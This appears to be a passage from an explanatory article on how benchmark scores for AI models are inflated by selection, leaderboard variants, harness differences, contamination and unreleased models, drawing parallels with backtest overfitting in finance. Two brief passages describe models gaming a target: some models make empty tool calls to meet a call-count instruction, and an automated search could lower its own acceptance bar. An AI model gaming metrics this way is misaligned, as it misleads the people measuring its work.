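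A firm that reruns the benchmark with the winning configuration loses only the luck that came from the original run. If it uses the configuration on new questions, it also loses any advantage from benchmark questions that happened to suit that configuration. In the earlier breakdown of the hypothetical firm's shortfall, only the first loss counts as selection inflation, and the second counts as part of the change of tasks. Selection inflation accounted for 2 points of that shortfall. With the developer's standard error of up to 1.4 points, picking the best of seven or eight equally good configurations could have inflated the score by that much.

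On actual leaderboards, the formula for equal and independent configurations can be far too pessimistic. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation of the top score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, found the leader on that sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the results and scaled the average down to allow for the smaller sample.

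By one estimate, luck added 0.9 points to the 79.2% scored by the two tied leaders in a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard. The leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model with its harness. If all the entries had been equally good and their results independent, the estimate would have been about 4.9 points. It is smaller because most entries were well behind the leaders, and strong models tend to solve many of the same tasks.

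Even 0.9 points matters when leads are small. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the top 13 entries. Their corrections across the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. They checked the method by choosing leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They did not estimate how much scores would change if the models answered again.

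### Luck and real improvement

Most of these calculations so far have assumed that the configurations are equally good. If some are better than others, choosing the highest score will also tend to pick a better one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average is real. That share is the variance of the configurations' true scores divided by the variance of their measured scores, and the rest of the lead is luck.

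Suppose the true scores of ten configurations have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measurement has an independent error of 3.1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 4.3, and the highest will be about 6.8 points above average. About 3.3 of those points are real improvement, which a deployer could expect on new tasks of the same kind, and the other 3.5 are luck. The developer was right to choose this configuration, but publishing its score without a correction would overstate its performance.

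Accepting only changes that appear to help creates a further bias. If a change lowers the true score by 1 point and the measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an apparent gain of about half a point on average. A developer who tests many harmful changes will therefore keep some of them and believe that each one helped.

Combining several of the best-scoring changes can inflate a score more than picking the single best one. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, built share portfolios from random signals with no power to predict returns. Combining the best k of n signals produced almost as much bias as picking the single best of nᵏ, so combining the best three of 20 is almost as bad as picking the best of 8,000. Harness changes don't combine as neatly as shares in a portfolio, so the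 exact rule may not carry over. But a developer who keeps every change that raised the score on one set of tasks should test the finished harness on a different set.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect of selecting the highest-scoring prompt in automatic prompt tuning. They used two tuning methods on 11 open models and tested the resulting prompts on maths and law questions. The highest score among a model's tuned prompts exceeded the study's reference score by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on subject and method. For maths with random search, the highest score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

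Luck explains only part of those gaps, because the best prompt really is better than the average one. The reference is an average over all the tuned prompts on the shortlist, and it favors the better ones only slightly, giving a prompt that scores 10 points higher about 11% more weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two reporting rules differ. They also chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging the results over ten splits. The highest score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points above that average, and that difference is probably a better estimate of the luck.

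### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and could then publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. In their simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, although a summary in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

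In a test on the site itself, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's operators dispute much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they object that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Their own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also point out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test private variants if the site has capacity. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a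 benchmark's job.

The operators are right about the distinction, since a developer that releases the best of 27 different models may well be giving its users a better one. But luck can still matter when the scores are imprecise. The two identical copies had error margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. The operators' figure is lower partly because it assumes 3,000 votes, which make each score more precise.

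Chatbot Arena can also reduce this bias in a way that a fixed benchmark can't, because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. Their votes can't have influenced which variant the developer chose, so the bias shrinks as they accumulate. In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena was marking any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it had enough fresh ones. Developers may still test several variants, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

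Collecting new votes doesn't correct for a developer tailoring its model to Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of the site's data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on similar prompts, rose from 23.5% with no such data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture. Performance on other tasks improved little. The site's operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Still, repeat tests on ArenaHard would keep showing this kind of gain, while most of it would disappear in a deployer's own work.

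### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Machine-learning researchers have designed their own protections for reused test data. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for competitions in which entrants adjust their work after each score and resubmit. The organiser keeps the answers secret and reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by at least a fixed step. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score. With a step of one point, an entrant at 75.0% who submits a version that scores 75.4% learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement, so small lucky gains can't guide the next submission.

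The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues published in the same year, protects data that an analyst wants to consult many times. The analyst can explore a training set freely, but a program controls access to the held-out set. When the analyst asks about a result, the program compares that result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. After a limited number of disagreements, the analyst needs new data.

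Both methods require someone other than the developer to control the answers. An organiser with secret tasks could use either method, but neither can protect SWE-bench Verified or GPQA Diamond, which any developer can download and run a thousand times in private. For these benchmarks, a reader can correct the published score only if the developer discloses the number of trials.

Automated searches make that number easy to record, because the software can log every trial. Gençay had AI models search for trading strategies, with about 100 candidates in each search. All 16 ordinary searches reported a strategy. In another 37 searches, a candidate had to meet a threshold like that of the deflated Sharpe ratio, which the software updated after every trial, and 36 of them ended without an acceptable strategy. On later data, none of the strategies selected with or without the threshold had a return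 clearly different from zero.

The searches also contained fewer distinct ideas than the number of candidates suggests. Gençay's main estimate is that 100 candidates were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones, though another measure in the same paper gives about 14 to 32. If every configuration had a true accuracy of 75% on a 198-question benchmark, the best score would exceed that by 7.8 points on average with 100 independent trials and by 4.3 with seven. A developer that reports only the number of trials may therefore make its score look more inflated than it is.

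An automated search could also learn to lower its own bar by adding many mediocre near-copies of configurations it has already tried. The extra trials raise the bar, but their similar results reduce the variation between trials, which lowers it by more. Gençay's two defences are to set a minimum variance before the search starts and to prevent the bar from ever falling.

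## What happens when others run the strategy or the model

Finance researchers can check for overfitting by tracking how strategies perform after their designers have finished developing them. Similarly, AI researchers can run the same model on the same tasks again to see whether outsiders can reach the published score. They can also give the model new tasks of the same kind to see whether the score depended on the old ones. A model can reach its published score on the old tasks and still do worse on new ones.

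### 888 trading algorithms

Quantopian was an online platform where users wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. In 2016, four of its researchers, Thomas Wiecki, Andrew Campbell, Justin Lent and Jessica Stauth, published a study of 888 of these algorithms. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, developers could use prices from 2010 until they deployed their algorithms in the first half of 2015, and the researchers then ran every algorithm on prices from June 2015 to February 2016. Both tests were simulations with estimated trading costs, so the differences in performance came from the new prices and not from the difficulties of real trading.

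Trading algorithms' backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in their later results, according to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*. Algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to do slightly worse afterwards. Risk was much easier to predict. Past volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility, and the largest past fall from a peak explained 34% of the variation in the largest later fall.

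The 2.5% figure could occur without any overfitting, because nine months is a very short time in which to measure a Sharpe ratio. The standard error is about 1.15, which is larger than most good strategies' true ratios. If each algorithm's true ratio stayed constant over time, and these ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 across algorithms, a five-year backtest would explain only about 9% of the variation in the nine-month results. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would explain 2%. Volatility takes much less data to measure, which is probably why it was so predictable.

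The effect of repeated backtesting is better evidence. The more days of backtesting a developer ran, the further the algorithm's later Sharpe ratio fell below the backtested one. Bad luck in the later period should affect heavily and lightly tested algorithms alike, so this pattern points to overfitting. Overfitting may be less severe among professionals, since many Quantopian users may not have known how to guard against it. The backtests and later results also covered a narrow range of market conditions, since most of those years fell within one long rising market with low volatility.

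### 215 bank products

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied strategies that investment banks were selling. These products trade by fixed rules, usually to earn the return from a factor such as value or momentum. The researchers began with about 3,000 products and kept 215, from 15 banks, that were distinct and had enough data. The average product had 10.7 years of backtested results and 4.6 years of live results.

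LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio across 215 products was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live, a fall of about three-quarters. Only 18 products did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. Some investors halve a backtested ratio as a precaution, but that would still have overstated the typical product's live ratio.

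The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain the result. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) describes a second comparison, between the last three years of each backtest and the first three years of live trading. The median fall was still 62%, and the same number of products had negative ratios.

The most complex products lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because each extra rule or filter gives the designer more versions to try. But the study can't rule out that markets changed in ways that hurt complex strategies more.

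### Why the returns fell

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Chang Liu, 2026) proposes a different main cause. The study covers 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. Rescaled to the same volatility, the strategies returned an average of 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after. Liu argues that institutions launch a type of strategy when it has been doing well, and that its good run then ends.

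To test this, Liu compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type. An extra percentage point of backtested return predicted 0.14 points of extra live return without this comparison, but only 0.03 points with it. The backtest's predictive power therefore came mostly from how the whole type was doing, and very little from the particular strategy.

Liu's evidence on the timing of launches is weaker. Strategies launched after the worst conditions for their type improved by about 0.8 points, while those launched after the best conditions fell by 3.5 to 4.5, but the margins of error are wide. The regression that Liu presents as proof contradicts the claim that strategies launched in good times fell further behind their peers. The study defines decay as the live return minus the backtested one, so the positive coefficient means a smaller relative fall.

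The third explanation is competition. Once investors learn of a profitable strategy, they copy it and push prices until the profit shrinks. Liu found that the average fall was no larger when many similar strategies launched in the same year. An earlier study, which Liu cites, found that the Sharpe ratios of 60 published share-trading strategies fell by 43% on average after publication, and its researchers blamed mostly overfitting. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or heavy dependence on a few extreme observations, explained about 15% of the differences in decline. Measures of how easily other investors could trade the strategy explained almost nothing more. But the year of publication explained twice as much as the signs of overfitting, and it could reflect either overfitting or competition, because later researchers had searched the same data more thoroughly and later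 investors copied published ideas faster.

Tuning harnesses and prompts on a benchmark is AI's direct counterpart to overfitting a strategy. Favourable conditions have only a partial counterpart. A benchmark's tasks are the same in the developer's run and a deployer's, so less favourable tasks can't explain a lower score on a re-run. But a developer chooses which benchmark results to publish and may pick those that suit its model. Liu's remedy would still help a buyer, because a model's lead over its rivals on the same tasks is more informative than its score alone.

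Competition has no counterpart in AI, because a model doesn't become less accurate when more people use it. A published trading strategy earns less as investors copy it, but a published benchmark can yield higher scores as its tasks and answers enter the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as the reason to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

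### Running the same test again

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with its own runs of eight models, one from each developer:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
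| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the models rank in the same order in both columns. Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But the comparison could easily have missed a small bias, because a difference had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. Mistral didn't publish a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. The other seven published scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, so they could contain a little selection inflation or none.

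GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because the model only has to read a question and choose an answer. Coding agent results are harder to reproduce, and attempts have had very different results. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) closely reproduced OpenAI's published scores for its open model gpt-oss-20b. With the harness the paper describes, the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with OpenAI's 60.7% and 53.2%.

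*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the score of OpenSWE-32B, an open coding model whose developers had published a result of 62.4% on the same benchmark. The researchers downloaded the released model, matched its temperature, context length and limit of 300 steps, and got the harness settings from the developers, but the model scored 44.0%. They ran only 100 of the 500 tasks, but the gap is almost four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless those 100 were harder than the rest. Some difference that affected the score remained despite the developers' help.

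Epoch AI has had trouble running SWE-bench Verified too. In February 2026, it replaced its harness and changed the task environments and token limits. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI retested the same models. Anyone who had used the earlier results to check developers' claims would have found shortfalls caused partly by Epoch AI's own setup.

With the new setup, some of Epoch AI's scores were still lower than OpenAI's. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Epoch AI's new scores as 68% for GPT-5.1, compared with OpenAI's 76.3%, and 74% for GPT-5.2, compared with OpenAI's 80.0%. The post attributes the differences to the harness, but it doesn't compare effort settings, which could also have contributed. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines but estimates that this changes scores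 by only about 0.1 points.

### 66 published scores in one harness

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tried to reach model developers' reported coding scores with a single harness, Simple Strands Agent, which gives the model a command line and a few tools for reading and editing files. Much of the design aims to ensure that the harness executes the model's actions correctly and reports the results accurately. For example, it rejects an edit that could apply to several places in a file, and it shows the model exactly what each successful edit changed. When a command produces too much text, the harness cuts the middle and keeps the end, where test results usually appear.

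In one case, another open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, issued a correct request to read a file, but a fault in the software serving the model garbled the request. The harness returned an error stating that no such tool existed. The model treated the error as its own mistake, tried again several times, and eventually gave up on reading the file.

Gupta and colleagues also adapted the harness to each family of models. They gave GPT models the editing format that suits them best. Claude models did better when instructed to make 50 or more tool calls, but Gemini and Grok models followed such targets literally and made empty calls to reach them. The researchers ran each model five times on each benchmark and averaged the results. In the table, a score counts as reproduced if the published figure lies within the 95% confidence interval around their own average. A negative shortfall means the new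 scores were higher than the published ones.

| Benchmark | Published scores | Reproduced | Exceeded | Not reached | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.9 |
| DeepSWE | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 66 | 44 | 17 | 5 | −1.4 |

The harness reproduced or exceeded 61 of the 66 scores and fell short on the other five by less than four points each. This is good evidence that developers reported their scores honestly and that others can repeat them. If developers had routinely published their luckiest runs, the average of five new runs should have been lower, but on SWE-bench Verified the average difference was only 0.1 points.

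The result is less reassuring for a deployer that uses a harness without modifying it. GPT-5.2 scored 79.3% in Gupta and colleagues' harness but 74% in Epoch AI's, so OpenAI's 80.0% was obtainable, but not with every reasonable setup. Gupta and colleagues say they beat the default open-source harnesses that most people use, but they offer few direct comparisons. The closest are for six models on DeepSWE, which the benchmark's makers tested with a simple open-source harness called mini-swe-agent. In Gupta and colleagues' harness, GPT-5.5 scored 7.5 points higher, two Claude models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and the other three models scored slightly lower. The average gain was only 1.6 points, but whether a deployer loses much by using a default harness depends on the model.

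There are reasons to discount the 61 a little. The researchers work for AWS, which develops the Strands family of harnesses. They experimented to find which instructions suited which models, and if they did so on the benchmark tasks, selection may have inflated their own scores somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks, the confidence intervals extend about four points either way, so a published score could be three points too high and still count as reproduced.

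The comparison on SWE-Bench Pro is uncertain because the benchmark can leak solutions. Each task gives the model a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed, but the public copies also contain later versions of the code, so a model that looks through the project's history can find the human solution. When Gupta and colleagues removed the later versions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%. Anthropic had published 53.4%, so the harness scored either about four points higher or almost three points lower, depending on whether Anthropic's test had the same leak. Deployers can't obtain the points that come from the leak, because their projects' histories don't contain fixes for bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

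Published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can instead understate what a deployer would get. The benchmark limits the time and memory for each task, and downloading software or waiting for a busy server uses up some of that time. Without the limits, most models scored about 5 to 10 points higher. Opus 4.6 reached 83.1%, compared with 73.9% under the limits and Anthropic's published 65.4%. A firm that can let a job run for an extra hour could therefore do much better than the published score, while one with a slow connection and the same time limits could do worse.

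### Complaints from users

Specialists who spend months on a harness aren't typical deployers. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read a random sample of 662 threads in which more ordinary users discussed 38 popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only 12 were about benchmarks, and about half of those involved trouble reproducing a published result.

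One user expected an accuracy of 68.4% and got 66.64%. Another, using their own prompt, got 20.2 from the model Fuyu-8B on a test of questions about images and asked for the script behind the published result. Both users were probably missing information about the test setup, not the model.

Some of the users who complained had followed the recommended settings and still couldn't match the published score. About six complaints can't show how often this happens, because people rarely start a discussion to report an expected result, and most users never run a benchmark. The sample also excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

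### Rebuilt test sets

All of these re-runs used the original tasks, so they couldn't show whether a model had learned the answers or whether its developer had tuned it to the test. Detecting either requires new tasks, and testing a model on those is closer to trying a strategy on new prices. The 61 reproduced scores therefore can't be fairly compared with the 18 bank products that matched their backtests to judge whether AI developers are more honest than banks.

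The best-known experiment of this kind predates large language models. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made new test sets for two standard collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their ranking barely changed.

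Models that did better on the old images generally lost less accuracy on the new ones. Many people had expected to find overfitting, because researchers had used the old images to compare models for years. But if overfitting had been the main cause of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had benefited from the most trial and error on those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in how the Berkeley team had matched the difficulty of the images. After correcting for it, they estimated a drop of 3.6 points instead of 11.7.

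Later work on language models found more overfitting, but not in every model. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, wrote roughly 1,200 new school maths problems in the style of the popular benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in a few model families almost every model did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Language models can memorise test questions that appear on the web, which was much less of a risk for the image classifiers in Recht's study.

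For coding, the evidence from new tasks is harder to interpret. AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI tools, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 62.8% of a set of new programming problems. Gupta and colleagues measured the same model at 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may explain some of the 17-point difference, but the new problems may just be harder. Nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty the way the image researchers tried to.

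Benchmark makers also change tasks to fix them. According to *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some because the instructions didn't match the tests and others because the task's resources were wrong. A deployer that runs the newer version shouldn't expect to match a score from the older one.

### Scores and rankings

The image experiments suggest that rankings are more reliable than scores, and many buyers assume the same of AI benchmarks generally. Gupta and colleagues give both a published score and a new one for each model, so the two rankings can be compared. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Calculated from their figures, the correlation is 0.98 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.73 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.65 on DeepSWE.

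The ranking held on SWE-bench Verified because the models' published scores are far apart, ranging from 51.6% to 96.0%. On DeepSWE, 14 of the 17 models have published scores within nine points of each other. Their scores changed by about three points on average in the new harness, but that was enough to move Kimi K3 from 11th place to second and GPT-5.5 from 13th to fifth. Rankings hold up well when a change affects every model about equally, as slightly harder images did. Changing the harness helps some models more than others, so it can reorder closely ranked models even when most of the published scores are still roughly right.

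How closely a deployer can match a published score depends largely on its setup work. On a question-and-answer test like GPQA Diamond, standard prompts are enough to get within about three points. On coding benchmarks, a team that adapts its harness to each model family can expect to match most scores from the leading developers, while a general-purpose harness may lose six to eight points with some models. OpenSWE-32B's 18-point gap suggests that these expectations do not hold for every smaller developer.

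## The model tested and the model served

A deployer can copy the evaluator's harness, pay for the same number of attempts and still fall short of the reported score because its requests go to a different model. In the breakdown of the hypothetical coding firm's 16-point shortfall, this step accounted for 3 points, but it can account for far more. The developer may withhold the tested model, sell it only to selected customers, or release a different version under the same name. A provider may also send some requests to a weaker model, or run the right model on badly configured servers.

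### Results from unreleased models

In December 2026, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator (a rule that moves the points of a space) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Anthropic's counterexample shows that the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal Claude research model, and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three independent proof checkers accepted it.

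The proof would be just as valid if the model had failed a thousand times first. Choosing which results to report can inflate a benchmark score, but a sound checker will still reject a false proof. A mathematician with a different problem also needs to know things like how often the model succeeds, what an attempt costs and how much help the model needs. Checking the proof won't show any of this, and the mathematician can't investigate it without access to the model.

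OpenAI has published some of the relevant figures for one of its models. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it began training the model on August 28, 2026, and within four weeks the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. In October, OpenAI released 722 of the model's manuscripts in 372 families of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026), and most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

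These figures allow a rough estimate of the time spent per success. The model succeeded on about 9% of the attempted problems if each family corresponds to one problem, or 18% if each manuscript does. The three-hour average covers only the results. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 17 per manuscript and 32 per family. The true figure could be much lower if OpenAI stopped hopeless attempts early, or much higher if it let them run on.

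OpenAI disclosed less about ten results that it announced in the summer. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If one attempt in ten worked, each proof would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failed attempts. The results came from an internal version of Astra, so no customer could have bought the same work at either price.

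The amount of human guidance also varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the whole hypothesis with Claude (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The second attempt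 had an expert and perhaps a better model, so the two cases don't show how much the guidance helped.

People can also help by choosing among a model's answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* contains its entries to a set of research problems that mathematicians published in early 2026. The company disclosed that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. They also asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. A deployer without mathematicians on its staff can't provide this help.

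### The 3SUM proof and the models on sale

Better evidence about guidance comes from work on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) lowers that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. It also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The savings are tiny, but computer scientists had assumed such improvements were impossible and had relied on that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, which Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened.

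Williams later checked whether commercially available models could have done the same. The proof uses an approach that she and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried unsuccessfully several years earlier. She gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 Akmal's old notes and two published papers, and each model refuted a related set of conjectures in under half an hour. After a second prompt, each found an algorithm that implies the 3SUM result. Without the notes, both models failed at the first step in all three of their attempts, and Fable 5.1 once concluded that the route probably didn't lead to a refutation.

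There were only eight runs, but if the notes had made no difference, the chance that both successes would fall on the two runs with notes would be 1 in 28. The harder objection is that Williams already knew the approach worked and which paper contained the missing piece. She argues that the prompts revealed nothing beyond her group's notes and a paper already within the model's knowledge. That is true, but a researcher without hindsight might have tried many other combinations first. On this problem, the released models were almost good enough for a specialist with the right unpublished notes, while anyone else would probably have got nothing from them.

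In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, partly because access is unequal. It also wants people to understand the results. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked algorithm for a central problem in logic, but a label on its public page states that people understand only some parts. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which refuted the same hypothesis a day earlier, calls its manuscripts "raw research data". A deployer that has to explain or adapt such a result would need to pay for experts as well as computing.

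Deployers can sometimes benefit from an unreleased model without using it. In an earlier project to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on rented computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the vast majority of protein designers couldn't afford this. An internal research model then made more than 30 of the field's open-source models about four times faster on average, and Anthropic published the code. If running those models accounts for most of the cost, the same work might now cost about $2,500 per target.

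### o3 and Llama 4

A released model can differ from the tested model of the same name. The best-known cases are OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024 and released in April 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also released in April 2025.

| Test | Version behind the headline | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| o3 on FrontierMath | about 25% | about 10% |
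| Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place | 32nd place |

ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier ARC Prize benchmark of visual puzzles. The two December scores came from 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle, so the fall in score partly reflects a large cut in sampling. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, used less compute at every setting, and was tuned for chat and other products. The preview had also trained on part of the benchmark's public training set, which the rules allowed, but the released model had trained on none of it.

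Epoch AI, which ran the later FrontierMath test, said the scores might differ because OpenAI used a stronger harness or more compute, or because the two tests covered different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. A careful reader could have used that figure, but no customer could buy the version that scored 25%. These explanations could all be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the 15-point gap without a test of both versions under the same conditions.

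Meta entered an "experimental" chat version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena, one of many variants it had tested privately, and released a different version for download. It had disclosed that the entry was optimised for conversation, but the site's operators said it should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score and added the released version, which ranked 30 places lower. Meta denied training on test sets and attributed users' mixed experiences partly to hosts that were still fixing their setups. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis, which voters liked. Firms that wanted a chatbot could not download that version, though the released model may have been better for those that wanted short summaries.

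### Restricted models and rerouted requests

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as Anthropic's most capable to date, with a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that, because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Everyone else had to use an older model. Even the selected organisations weren't guaranteed the headline results. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using the model to look for cryptographic weaknesses, and insisted in its prompts that the model ignore the easy finds.

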